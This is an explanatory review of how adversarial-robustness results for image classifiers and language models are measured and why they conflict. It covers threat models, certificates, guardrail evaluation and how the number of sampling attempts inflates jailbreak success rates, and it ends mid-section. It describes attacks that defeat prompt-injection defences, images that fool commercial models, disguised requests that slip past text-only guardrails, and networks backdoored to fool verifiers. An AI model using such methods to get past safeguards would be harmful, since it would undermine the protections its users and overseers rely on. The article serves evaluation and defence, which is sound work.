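# Conflicting evidence on adversarial defences: why published results disagree and change, and how to act on them

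## What a robustness result claims and how it can be overturned

An adversarial defence is a method for keeping a machine-learning model working when someone feeds it hostile inputs. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reported that hostile instructions hidden in outside data hijacked its defended language model in about 2% of cases on a standard test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked the same defence in the same setting with a search method that used failed attempts to improve later ones, and succeeded in 96% of cases.

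Reversals like this have a long history. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, describes how defences repeatedly looked strong against weak attacks and then failed against better ones. The earlier figure need not be a mistake, and the reason lies in what a robustness figure measures.

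### Hostile inputs and the defences against them

An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks by following the gradient, which measures how the model's output changes with each pixel value.

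The technique still works on commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available models to alter images, then showed the images to products such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify a person or let sexual content past a filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

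Language models brought other kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to extract output that the developer meant to block. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them while working for the user. The danger is greater when the model runs as an agent with tools that let it send messages or delete files.

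Usage of these terms varies. Vassilev and colleagues call the planted kind "indirect" prompt injection and use "direct" only when the user is the attacker. Chen and colleagues defend only against the indirect kind and exclude jailbreaks from their scope. Zhang and colleagues point out that an adversarial image differs from both, because the model follows its rules but misreads the image. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this misreading.

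Defences vary as much as attacks. Some developers train the model on examples of attacks, and others add protective wording to its prompt. Others use a guardrail, a separate model that inspects the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it classifies as unsafe.

### The threat model

A claim that a defence works is incomplete without a threat model, the set of stated assumptions about an attacker under which the defence is claimed to hold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a methodological guide for the field, divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

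- **Goal.** An attacker may want any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer. In malware detection only one direction usually matters, since the attacker wants a malicious program to pass as harmless.
- **Knowledge.** A white-box attacker sees the model's internals. A black-box attacker sees only its outputs, which may include confidence scores or just the final answer. Intermediate cases go by the name "grey-box".
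- **Capability.** For images, authors usually set a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In malware detection the size of the change matters less, provided that the altered program still does its damage.

Chen and colleagues define a threat model for prompt injection. Their attacker may insert or alter text in untrusted data, and knows the user's request and the template that wraps it. The attacker may not change trusted messages or which parts of the input count as trusted. An attack succeeds when the model's response or action fulfils the attacker's objective, even if the agent also finishes the user's task.

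Without limits on the attacker, a claim of robustness is hardly scientific. Either no experiment could contradict it, or a trivial one would, since an attacker who may replace the whole image always wins. An attack meant to refute the claim must respect the same limits. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand changes of total (Euclidean) size up to 1.5. An attack that respects a different limit, say 0.1 on each pixel, may reveal something useful about the system, but it does not refute the claim.

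Most results are reported as robust accuracy or attack success rate (ASR). Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. ASR is the share of attack goals that a judge (a person, a rule or another model) counts as achieved. The two need not add up to 100%. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 clean images right, and an attack makes it misclassify 45 of those. Its robust accuracy is 45%, but the ASR is 50% if the evaluator counts only the 90 images it originally got right.

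### The worst case, and why evaluators can only estimate it

Security depends on the best attack that the threat model allows. Carlini and colleagues write this as an expected worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the model. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The distance $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far an altered input $x'$ is from the original, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change that most increases the loss on one input, and the outer part averages the resulting loss over all the inputs the model might receive. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs on which an ideal attacker can get a wrong answer, and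 true robust accuracy is one minus that share.

A few hundred or a few thousand test inputs are enough to estimate the average well, but the maximum is hard to find. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. With a budget of 8 steps in either direction, each value has up to 17 settings, so a single image has roughly $10^{3780}$ possible versions, far too many to check in practice. Random sampling hardly helps. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Text is even harder to search. Nasr and colleagues describe a vast, discrete space of possible prompts in which a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably.

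Evaluators therefore replace the maximum with the worst input that a particular attack finds. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) shows that this biases measured adversarial risk downwards, because a search can miss the worst input but cannot find anything worse than it. An ordinary test score can err in either direction, and more test images shrink that error, but only a better search can remove the bias in measured adversarial risk.

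Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's true and measured risk its "obscurity" to the attack. For example, PixelDefend, a defence for image classifiers, kept 75% accuracy under the original style of evaluation but less than 10% under their stronger attack, so at least 65 percentage points of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the original test.

### Bounds from below and from above

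An evaluator who cannot compute true robust accuracy can still bound it from above and below. The lower bound comes from certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated threat model can change the output on a given input.

Fix one model, one set of test inputs and one threat model. If someone has proved that the model answers an input correctly under every permitted change, then no successful attack on that input exists. If no successful attack exists, then whatever attack the evaluator ran must have failed. So every input that counts towards certified accuracy also counts towards true robust accuracy, and every input that counts there also counts towards accuracy under the attack. Adding up over the test set gives:

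**certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack actually tried**

If the evaluator counts an input as lost whenever any attack succeeds, adding attacks can lower the attacked accuracy but never raise it. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) follows this rule for networks that label every pixel of an image, keeping the most damaging of three attacks for each image. The gap between certified and attacked accuracy widened as the budget grew. Part of that gap comes from proofs that become looser at large budgets, and part may come from attacks that miss the worst case, which makes the attacked accuracy too high.

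A measured ASR, by contrast, is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. The 2% and 96% figures can therefore both be correct, because one attack showed a success rate of at least 2% and a stronger one showed at least 96%. But the lower figure does not show that attackers will rarely succeed. Zhang and colleagues also present their results as a lower bound, because they deliberately used a technique from 2016 and a real attacker could try many images in private before releasing the one that works.

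For quantum classifiers, which sort data using quantum states, *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) states the argument for single inputs as a "sandwich" theorem. The size of the smallest change that flips the answer lies between a certified safe distance and the distance at which an attack has succeeded. In experiments on superconducting hardware, the gap between these two bounds was typically under 0.003, so the true value was known almost exactly.

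*Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access* (2026) turns the two bounds into a decision rule. The evaluator picks a distance that matters in practice. If the certified safe distance is larger, the input is safe. If a misclassified input provably exists within the chosen distance, the claim is refuted. Any other result is inconclusive and calls for stronger attacks. On one benchmark in that work, random search and two standard gradient attacks found no misclassified inputs and so gave no upper limit on robustness, but a mathematical construction gave a meaningful one for all 20 inputs.

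Outside small models, most results fall in the inconclusive zone. Carlini and colleagues note that certificates usually cover only the inputs that someone checked and guarantee nothing about new ones. Vassilev and colleagues add that formal verification is resource-intensive and does not yet scale to today's large models. A typical language-model defence therefore has a certified robustness of zero, and attacks are the only evidence of how robust it is.

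A defence is robust on an input only if no permitted attack works, so one valid attack is enough to show that it fails on that input, and enough such attacks overturn a published robustness rate. A failed attack doesn't by itself show that the defence is robust, because another permitted attack may work. According to Nasr and colleagues, the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

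A failed attack is still some evidence that a defence is robust. Uesato and colleagues suggest judging how much by asking whether the attack would have found harmful inputs if they existed. In their results, the attack that cut several defences' accuracy to near zero left adversarial training, which feeds a model freshly generated attacks as it learns, at about its original 47%. Because that attack had already broken other defences, its failure here is much stronger evidence than a failure by an attack with no such record.

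### Assuming an attacker who knows the defence

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so long as the key remains secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. An evaluator should assume that the attacker knows the defence in full, because its designers cannot count on keeping the algorithm secret, even when outsiders have no access to the model. This assumption is also safer, because a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge will survive one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

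Testing a robustness claim calls for an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs or tunes against the particular defence. The common alternative is a static attack set, a fixed collection of attacks from earlier work that succeeded against older systems and are not adapted to the new one. Even a sophisticated standard attack can fail when the defence is not robust. In gradient masking, for example, the defence disrupts the gradient that the attack follows, but the harmful inputs remain.

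Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defence to keep some secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for every input meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. Nasr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to computing power and give their attackers plenty of it. They see no real security in a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day.

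Few real attackers may work this hard. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, without optimisation. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters which fail against adaptive attacks still stop some unsophisticated ones. That is a fair reason to deploy such a filter, and it can support a claim explicitly limited to casual attackers, but not one about attackers in general.

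### Three explanations of a conflict

The inequality applies only to results that share a model, a threat model and a scoring method. Published results often don't, which is why Vassilev and colleagues call them "routinely incomparable". When two papers disagree about a defence, there are three explanations to test, starting with the one that takes the least work.

The papers may use different threat models. One evaluator may have allowed small changes to inputs by an attacker who sees only the model's outputs, while the other allowed larger changes by an attacker who sees everything. Both results can then be correct, each under its own threat model. Checking this takes little more than comparing the two threat models.

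Even when two papers address the same question, they may measure results differently. An evaluator who gives the attacker one try per goal will report a lower ASR than one who counts the best of many tries, and two judges can score the same response in opposite ways. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring system.

Once those differences are ruled out, the remaining explanation is that one attack was too weak. This takes the most work to establish, because it requires judging how hard the earlier evaluators tried and often running a better attack. It is also the only one of these explanations that overturns the earlier result as a guide to what a capable attacker can do. It appears to explain the conflict over Meta-SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues kept the agent setting and changed the attack, and Chen and colleagues now state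 in their own paper that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

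## First check: do the two papers assume the same attacker?

Comparing threat models takes no experiments. A reader can list the assumptions about the attacker in each paper's methods section and mark every point where the two lists differ.

| Field | What to look up | How a difference can explain a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong answer, one chosen wrong answer, or one particular harmful action | An attacker who accepts any wrong label succeeds at least as often as one who needs a chosen label |
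| Type of change | The norm (the rule for measuring a change), or another kind of change such as rotation, recolouring or new text | A defence against small pixel changes may do nothing against rotation |
| Size of change | The perturbation budget, and whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255 | A larger budget gives the attacker more options |
| Knowledge | Model weights, training data, the design of the defence | A white-box attacker can do whatever a black-box attacker can |
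| Access | Final answers only, or confidence scores too | Scores show an attacker whether a failed attempt came close |
| Queries and compute | Number of queries, attack steps and restarts | A short search finds fewer harmful inputs |
| What the defence may see | The input as the attacker sent it, or something more | A filter that reads a decoded message has an easier job than one that reads the coded version |

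Papers often leave assumptions about the attacker unstated. According to Carlini and colleagues, one that usually goes unstated is that the attacker edits the model's input directly. That is realistic for an image file, but a malware author controls a program and may not know which of its features the detector measures.

A limit on queries or computing can describe what the attacker is able to do, or only where the evaluators stopped testing. Suppose an online service locks an account after 1,000 queries and a paper claims robustness under that limit. An attack that needs 50,000 queries then lies outside the threat model. But if the evaluators stopped at 1,000 queries only because more would have exceeded their budget, the longer attack is a fair test and its success overturns their result.

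Some differences have a known direction. Let $S_1(x)$ be the set of altered inputs that the first paper's attacker may use in place of $x$, and $S_2(x)$ the set for the second. Write $R$ for true robust accuracy on the same model and test inputs. Then:

$$S_1(x)\subseteq S_2(x)\ \text{for every } x \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(S_2)\le R(S_1)$$

An attacker with more freedom can do at least as much damage as one with less, so lower accuracy in the paper that allows more freedom is consistent with the other paper's result. The results conflict when the attacker with less freedom did more damage. The attacker with more freedom could have used the same inputs, so its evaluation must have missed them.

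### Two image results that only seem to conflict

Two hypothetical papers test the same classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One reports 70% robust accuracy and the other 45%. The first gives the attacker a budget of 0.5 in the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change to the image. The second gives a budget of 8/255 in the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Both budgets are common, and recur among the defended models that Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) collected for *MultiRobustBench*, a comparison of defences across many attack types.

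A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255, or about 0.031, stays within the second budget, but the L2 length of that change is $0.031\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$, more than three times the first budget. An attacker who changes only one value, by 0.5, stays within the first budget but exceeds the second by a factor of 16. Each budget allows changes that exceed the other, so the model can be 70% robust to one attacker and 45% robust to the other.

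The two sets of permitted changes do overlap. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give a rule for converting between norms. In $d$ dimensions, a guarantee out to distance $r_p$ in one norm carries over to another norm only as far as

$$r_q=\min\left(d^{\,1/q-1/p},\,1\right) r_p$$

By this rule, an L2 guarantee of 0.5 covers L∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255, and an L∞ guarantee of 8/255 covers L2 changes only up to 0.031. The rule also applies to attacks. An attack that fools the classifier while changing no pixel value by more than 2/255 counts against the L2 claim, whichever norm it was designed for.

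The case is simpler when both papers use the same norm and only the budgets differ. Accuracy of 70% at 2/255 and 45% at 8/255 is to be expected, because the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. Accuracy of 60% at 8/255 and 50% at 4/255 would conflict, and the 60% would be too high. Notation can also make nearly equal budgets look different. In Dai and colleagues' comparison, the L2 budget is given as 128/255 for the defence with the best average score and 0.5 for the runner-up.

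### Attacks outside the stated threat model

An attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the limits that the defence's designers set. In the earlier example, the claim covered L2 changes up to 1.5, and the attack was limited to 0.1 per pixel value. On a CIFAR-10 image, moving all 3,072 values by 0.1 produces an L2 change of about 5.5, well outside the claim. Moving only 200 of them by 0.1 produces a change of about 1.4, so an attack that succeeds this way does break the defence. A reader should therefore check the measured size of the changes that succeeded rather than rely on the name of the attack.

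The rule settles who was right about a published claim, but a deployer is concerned with real attackers, who are not bound by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues call threat models based on norms highly limited and an imperfect match for real threats, but find them useful because they are so well defined. They add that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although resisting those changes does not show that it will resist realistic attackers.

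Dai and colleagues tested how well 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers resist attacks outside the usual limits. They ran nine types of attack on each classifier, including small shifts in pixel position, colour changes and elastic distortions, at 20 strengths per type. Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so they divided each model's robust accuracy by that of a reference model trained on the same attack, and multiplied by 100. The best average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76. No model scored above 3.30 on the attack that hurt it most.

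These scores are ratios to a reference model's accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. The second score, 3.30, therefore means that the model classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under that attack, less than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

A defence's average score measures how well it performs against an attacker who picks a method at random, while its worst-case score measures how well it performs against one who picks the best method available. The choice of score changes which defence looks best. The three models with the highest worst-case scores ranked only fourth to sixth on average, and they were the least accurate on unaltered images. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the model became less robust to elastic distortions.

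None of the 16 models had trained on all nine types of attack. A poor score on elastic distortion therefore doesn't contradict a claim of robustness to L2 changes, but it matters to a deployer whose images may arrive distorted. The worst-case score is also a harsh measure, since adding another attack can lower it but never raise it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an independent researcher's testing framework, reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for more recent models, which suggests that the problem persists.

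A deployer can add a third column to the comparison for the attacker they expect to face. If that attacker can rotate or recolour images, neither of the imaginary CIFAR-10 papers shows how well a defence would work against that attacker, even though both papers may be correct.

### What a certificate covers

Cullen and colleagues argue that people read too much into certificates, even though a certificate has its threat model built in. A certificate guarantees that inputs within a certain distance of a given input will get the same answer, but not that the answer is right.

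Researchers can report certified accuracy because they know the correct labels of their test images, but a deployed system has no such labels. If an attacker alters an image before it arrives, the system may certify the wrong answer. The certified distance then shows how far the altered image is from some other class, which may well be the correct one.

Randomised smoothing, a widely used way of producing certificates, shows why. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and takes a vote among the model's answers. The certified L2 radius is

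$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise, $p_1$ is a cautious low estimate of the winning class's share of the vote, $p_2$ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The correct label appears nowhere in the formula. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that picks the same class 75% of the time whatever the image shows. If the runner-up gets the other 25% and $\sigma$ is 0.5, every image receives a certified radius of about 0.34, including all those the classifier gets wrong.

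Such a certificate applies to the outcome of the vote, so an attack that fools the underlying network on a single noisy copy does not contradict it. The certificate also holds only with high probability, because the vote shares are estimated from a sample.

A certificate in one norm gives limited protection in another, as the conversion rule shows, and usually none against rotating or shifting the image. It also doesn't cover attackers who steal the model or plant hidden behaviour in it during training. Cullen and colleagues say that publishing certificates can help attackers learn where not to search, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

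They also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but expect the word "guarantee" to make deployers complacent about other security measures. That is a prediction about how people behave, and they call for research on how users understand such claims. Their argument does not weaken the mathematics of a correct certificate.

A certificate's correctness depends on the software that computed it. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested several verifiers, the programs that produce such proofs. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers on inputs chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else. They kept 206 of these planted failures, which standard attacks had not found despite heavy searching. Any verifier that declared the region around one of them safe was therefore wrong.

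Three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, made that mistake. On one network with nine planted failures, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each marked all nine regions as safe in one of their two modes. Both used the same software library, which treated two settings of one type of layer as always equal and produced wrong bounds without warning when they differed. The developers have since fixed the error. On most of the networks, no verifier gave a false result, but agreement between two verifiers is weak confirmation if they share code.

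Errors persist in newer tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect results or missing counterexamples for 8 of 13 programs. Agate, an early work in progress, had 955 and NeuralSAT had 94, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one and solved 3,164 problems. The organisers usually do not know the true answer, and they accept a proof of safety unless another program produces a valid counterexample. Some false proofs may therefore not have been counted.

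In the same competition, a tiny difference in threat model could make two opposite answers correct. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. So one program could prove a network safe within the limits while another found a failure just outside them, and both would score points. Since 2026 the altered input has had to stay within the limits, with no tolerance.

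Rounding causes a deeper problem in deployment, because a proof usually covers a network that calculates with perfect precision, while real computers round, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. In standard double precision, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ comes out as 0, but $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ comes out as 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and misbehave only on particular hardware or software. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour. Their attacker has to tamper with the network and know what environment it will run in, so the finding matters most to people who deploy models that someone else built.

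### What the defence was given to read

Papers describe what the attacker can see far more often than what the defence can see. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show how much can depend on what the defence can see. They placed WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two models that accept both text and images. Either the guardrail or the model could refuse a harmful request. When the guardrail blocked a request, the system returned a fixed sentence without running the model, so the researchers could count the guardrail's refusals separately from the model's. They tested three settings, with 100 prompts for each combination of model and attack.

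| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Refusals by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was inside an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A results table in a typical paper would name the guardrail, the models, the source of the harmful prompts and the judge, all of which were the same in every setting. It would then give a single rate of refusal or attack success, which combines the effects of the guardrail and the model. No column would show what the guardrail had read. A careful author might add a column showing whether the input was text or an image, which would distinguish the first row from the other two. Those two would still look alike, because the attacker sent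 the same disguised text in both.

Only the first two settings can occur in practice. A deployed guardrail never receives the original request, because the attacker disguises the request to hide it. An evaluator who supplies the original makes the defence look far better. In this experiment, attack success was 25–48% when the guardrail received the disguised request and 1% when it received the original. Compared with no guardrail, supplying the disguised request cut attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points, while supplying the original cut it by 38 to 59.

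The result in the first row of the table occurred because no image ever reached WildGuard. In a separate test without any disguise, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as text and none when the same words were sent as pictures. It also let through every harmless picture. A guardrail that could read images blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in either form. One undefended model gave harmful answers to 60% of these picture requests. The image-reading guardrail cut that figure to 2%, while two text-only guardrails left it at about 60%.

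Some defences are more sensitive than others to what input the evaluator gives them. ECSO checks a model's answer and, if it seems harmful, writes a new one from a caption of the image. Its largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3 when it received only what the attacker had sent. SemanticSmooth, which rewords the input several times and takes a vote among the answers, scored about the same with either input.

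Zhang, Guan and colleagues trace the problem to evaluation code. The ECSO implementation they started from has one field for the prompt, so it cannot record both the original request and the disguised version, and every stage of the defence reads whatever the field contains. They found related weaknesses in other released code but no published results inflated by them, and they call the problem a hazard, not a proven error across the field. The percentages come from two models and a few hundred prompts, and will differ on other systems. A system with a low share can still be safe, because the model may refuse on its own, but the guardrail deserves less of the credit, and a deployer who moves it to a more compliant model may lose most of the protection.

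When two papers disagree about a guardrail, the comparison should include the exact text or image that reached the guardrail, and should count the guardrail's blocks separately from the model's refusals. Evaluators who saved the responses can produce those counts without rerunning anything.

### From bounded pixels to any text and changed weights

Threat models have also widened over time, so "robust" may mean very different things in an older and a newer paper. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this change from early research on images, which had a clear goal (a wrong label), a clear limit (perhaps 8/255 per pixel value) and a clear measure (accuracy). Even that problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

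Limiting the attacker to a small budget was a rough way of making sure that the picture still showed the same thing. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, because the correct label changes as well. Jailbreak researchers almost always set no such limit and let the attacker write any text, because developers want a language model never to give out certain harmful content, whatever the user types. Prompt injection is just as unrestricted, although its goal is often easier to define, for example making an agent send an unauthorised email.

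Researchers next considered attackers who can change the model itself. Defending an image classifier against such an attacker would be pointless, because the attacker could simply retrain it to be wrong. But someone attacking a language model wants harmful information from it, and doesn't mind if it gets worse at everything else. With access to the weights, they can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) or prune it (remove some of its parts). In response, researchers have tried to build models that resist fine-tuning, or to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights altogether. These defences face an attacker who can change both the input and the model, and who is therefore strictly more powerful than one who can change only the input. They are also harder to evaluate. Rando and colleagues note that the space of possible weight changes often has about a thousand times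 as many dimensions as the space of inputs, so a test can more easily miss a working attack.

Two jailbreak papers are rarely as easy to compare as two image papers, mainly because text has no attack budget equivalent to the 8/255 limit used for images. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. For example, a user who supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it has technically obtained harmful output, but has exposed no new weakness. The judges that decide what is harmful are unreliable as well.

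Levels of access can still be ranked. An attacker who can change both the weights and the prompt can do everything that an attacker limited to the prompt can. If one paper reports that a model resists harmful prompts and another reports that fine-tuning removes its safeguards, the results are compatible. Which result matters to a deployer depends on whether its attackers can obtain the weights.

Rando and colleagues fear that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress, but they also present several opposing views, including that the field is finally studying the right problem. On this view, pixel budgets were always a simplification, and researchers could have invented similar limits for text, such as confining attacks to a short opening passage, but chose to face real attackers. Rando and colleagues agree that showing a serious weakness in a real system is useful even if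 nobody can define "harmful" precisely. They want researchers to make clear whether a paper aims to show such a weakness or to advance scientific understanding, which they think needs narrower and better-defined problems. Knowing the aim also helps readers, because only results on well-defined problems can be compared closely.

Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, whereas an image classifier must sometimes answer "guacamole" but not when it sees a cat. However, an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent, so it is hard to define what the model must never output and harder to test that it never does.

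Some companies rely on layers of safeguards and keeping the details secret to make failures rare. Rando and colleagues accept that this has clearly protected users, but they object that outsiders cannot test such systems properly. They point to earlier cases in which keeping researchers out led to serious security breaches.

The most common counter-argument is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may well be true in general, but they distinguish average from worst-case security. In their view, average security may be improving while worst-case security has barely changed, since most models still produce harmful output under attack. Both sides can be right because they assume different attackers. Every improvement in average security helps a company whose users mostly copy well-known jailbreaks, but average security offers much less protection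 against someone who will keep trying until one attempt yields dangerous instructions.

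## Second check: was success measured the same way?

Two papers can assume the same attacker but measure its success differently. For language models, the evaluator chooses the test prompts, the number of attempts, the model's settings and the judge, and some of these choices can change the attack success rate (ASR) by tens of percentage points. Judging an image classifier is simpler, because its label either matches the correct one or doesn't, but readers can mistake the gains from a better training run for the effect of a defence.

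### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares an ASR to the survival rate in a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years and 40% on the standard one, doctors use those figures to estimate how future patients will do. An ASR from 100 test prompts likewise matters because it estimates the chance that an attack succeeds on goals of that kind, which the paper calls the attack success probability.

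That probability is defined only when the evaluator has fixed the rule for what counts as success, the range of harmful goals the test prompts represent, and the attack conditions, including the number of attempts and the model's settings. If two papers fix these differently, their ASRs estimate different quantities.

A fair comparison therefore needs what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another fails this test, however many patients took part. A fair comparison also needs measurement validity, so each ASR must accurately measure the probability it stands for. A judge that mislabels responses undermines validity, as do test prompts that aren't really harmful.

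A larger test fixes neither problem, although it does reduce sampling error. If the measured ASR is 50%, going from 50 prompts to 500 cuts the 95% margin of error from about 14 percentage points to about 4, but a judge that is too lenient will be just as lenient on the extra responses.

One set of results can yield several ASRs. Suppose an evaluator tries three attack templates on each of 100 goals, and the templates succeed on 30, 25 and 20 goals with no overlap. The share of attempts that succeed is 25%, the best single template's success rate is 30%, and the share of goals on which at least one template works is 75%. Researchers call all three ASR. The label "Top-1" is also ambiguous, because Chouldechova and colleagues found one group using it for the best single template's success rate and another for the share of goals on which at least one template works.

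### One attempt or 392

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who had tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang's group reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for an established one. The established attack searched for a string of characters to add to each harmful prompt, taking 500 steps, and then generated one response. Huang's attack varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. It took eight responses from each of 49 combinations of settings, which gave it 392 chances per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one.

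If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p=0.01$ and $K=392$, this gives $1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98$. A prompt on which the attack works once in a hundred tries is therefore almost certain to count as a success, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 doesn't show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which the rival would also be counted as successful if any of 392 strings from its search worked.

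The number of attempts also changes how good a defence looks. Suppose a defence cuts an attack's chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.1%. An evaluator who allows one attempt sees the ASR fall by less than one percentage point. An evaluator who allows 392 attempts sees it fall from 98% to 32%. If the defence only halves the chance per attempt, to 0.5%, the second evaluator still measures an ASR of 86%.

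Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the formula can't be applied directly to an average single-attempt ASR. Two models could each give a harmful answer 20% of the time. One might always answer the same 20 prompts out of 100 and never answer the rest, so its ASR would stay at 20% however often the attacker tried. The other might have a 20% chance of answering any prompt on each attempt, so 49 attempts would get harmful answers to nearly all of them.

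Chouldechova and colleagues observed a version of this effect when they sampled 49 responses to each prompt under each of Huang's settings. The ASR for single responses stayed near 0.2 at most settings. But when a prompt counted as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the ASR rose with temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. At higher temperatures, success became less likely on many prompts, but other prompts went from almost no chance of success per response to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 attempts more likely.

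An attacker may not need a jailbreak if they can repeat the same prompt many times. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and gave each one, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Chu's group had reported 31% for a single response to the unchanged prompts and 88% for the best jailbreak with about 50 tries. The two groups used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, and 2.0 is an unusually high temperature. Even so, most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60% on that model, so any new attack should have to beat repeated asking.

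Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the exercise at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models locally. None of their 50 harmful requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B with a single response. When they made each request 100 times, 50% succeeded at least once according to the most careful of their three automated judges, and about 42% did according to an informal review by hand. They suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rarer without removing them, but they present this as a hypothesis because sampling more responses also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake.

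The number of attempts allowed can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on another open model, Vicuna. One uses nested fiction, and the other rewrites the request. They first gave the fiction attack one response per goal and the rewriting attack five separate searches of up to five rounds each. The rewriting attack led by 64% to 32%. When they allowed each attack at most five responses, the fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack also had fewer starting points in the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

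### Errors by the judge

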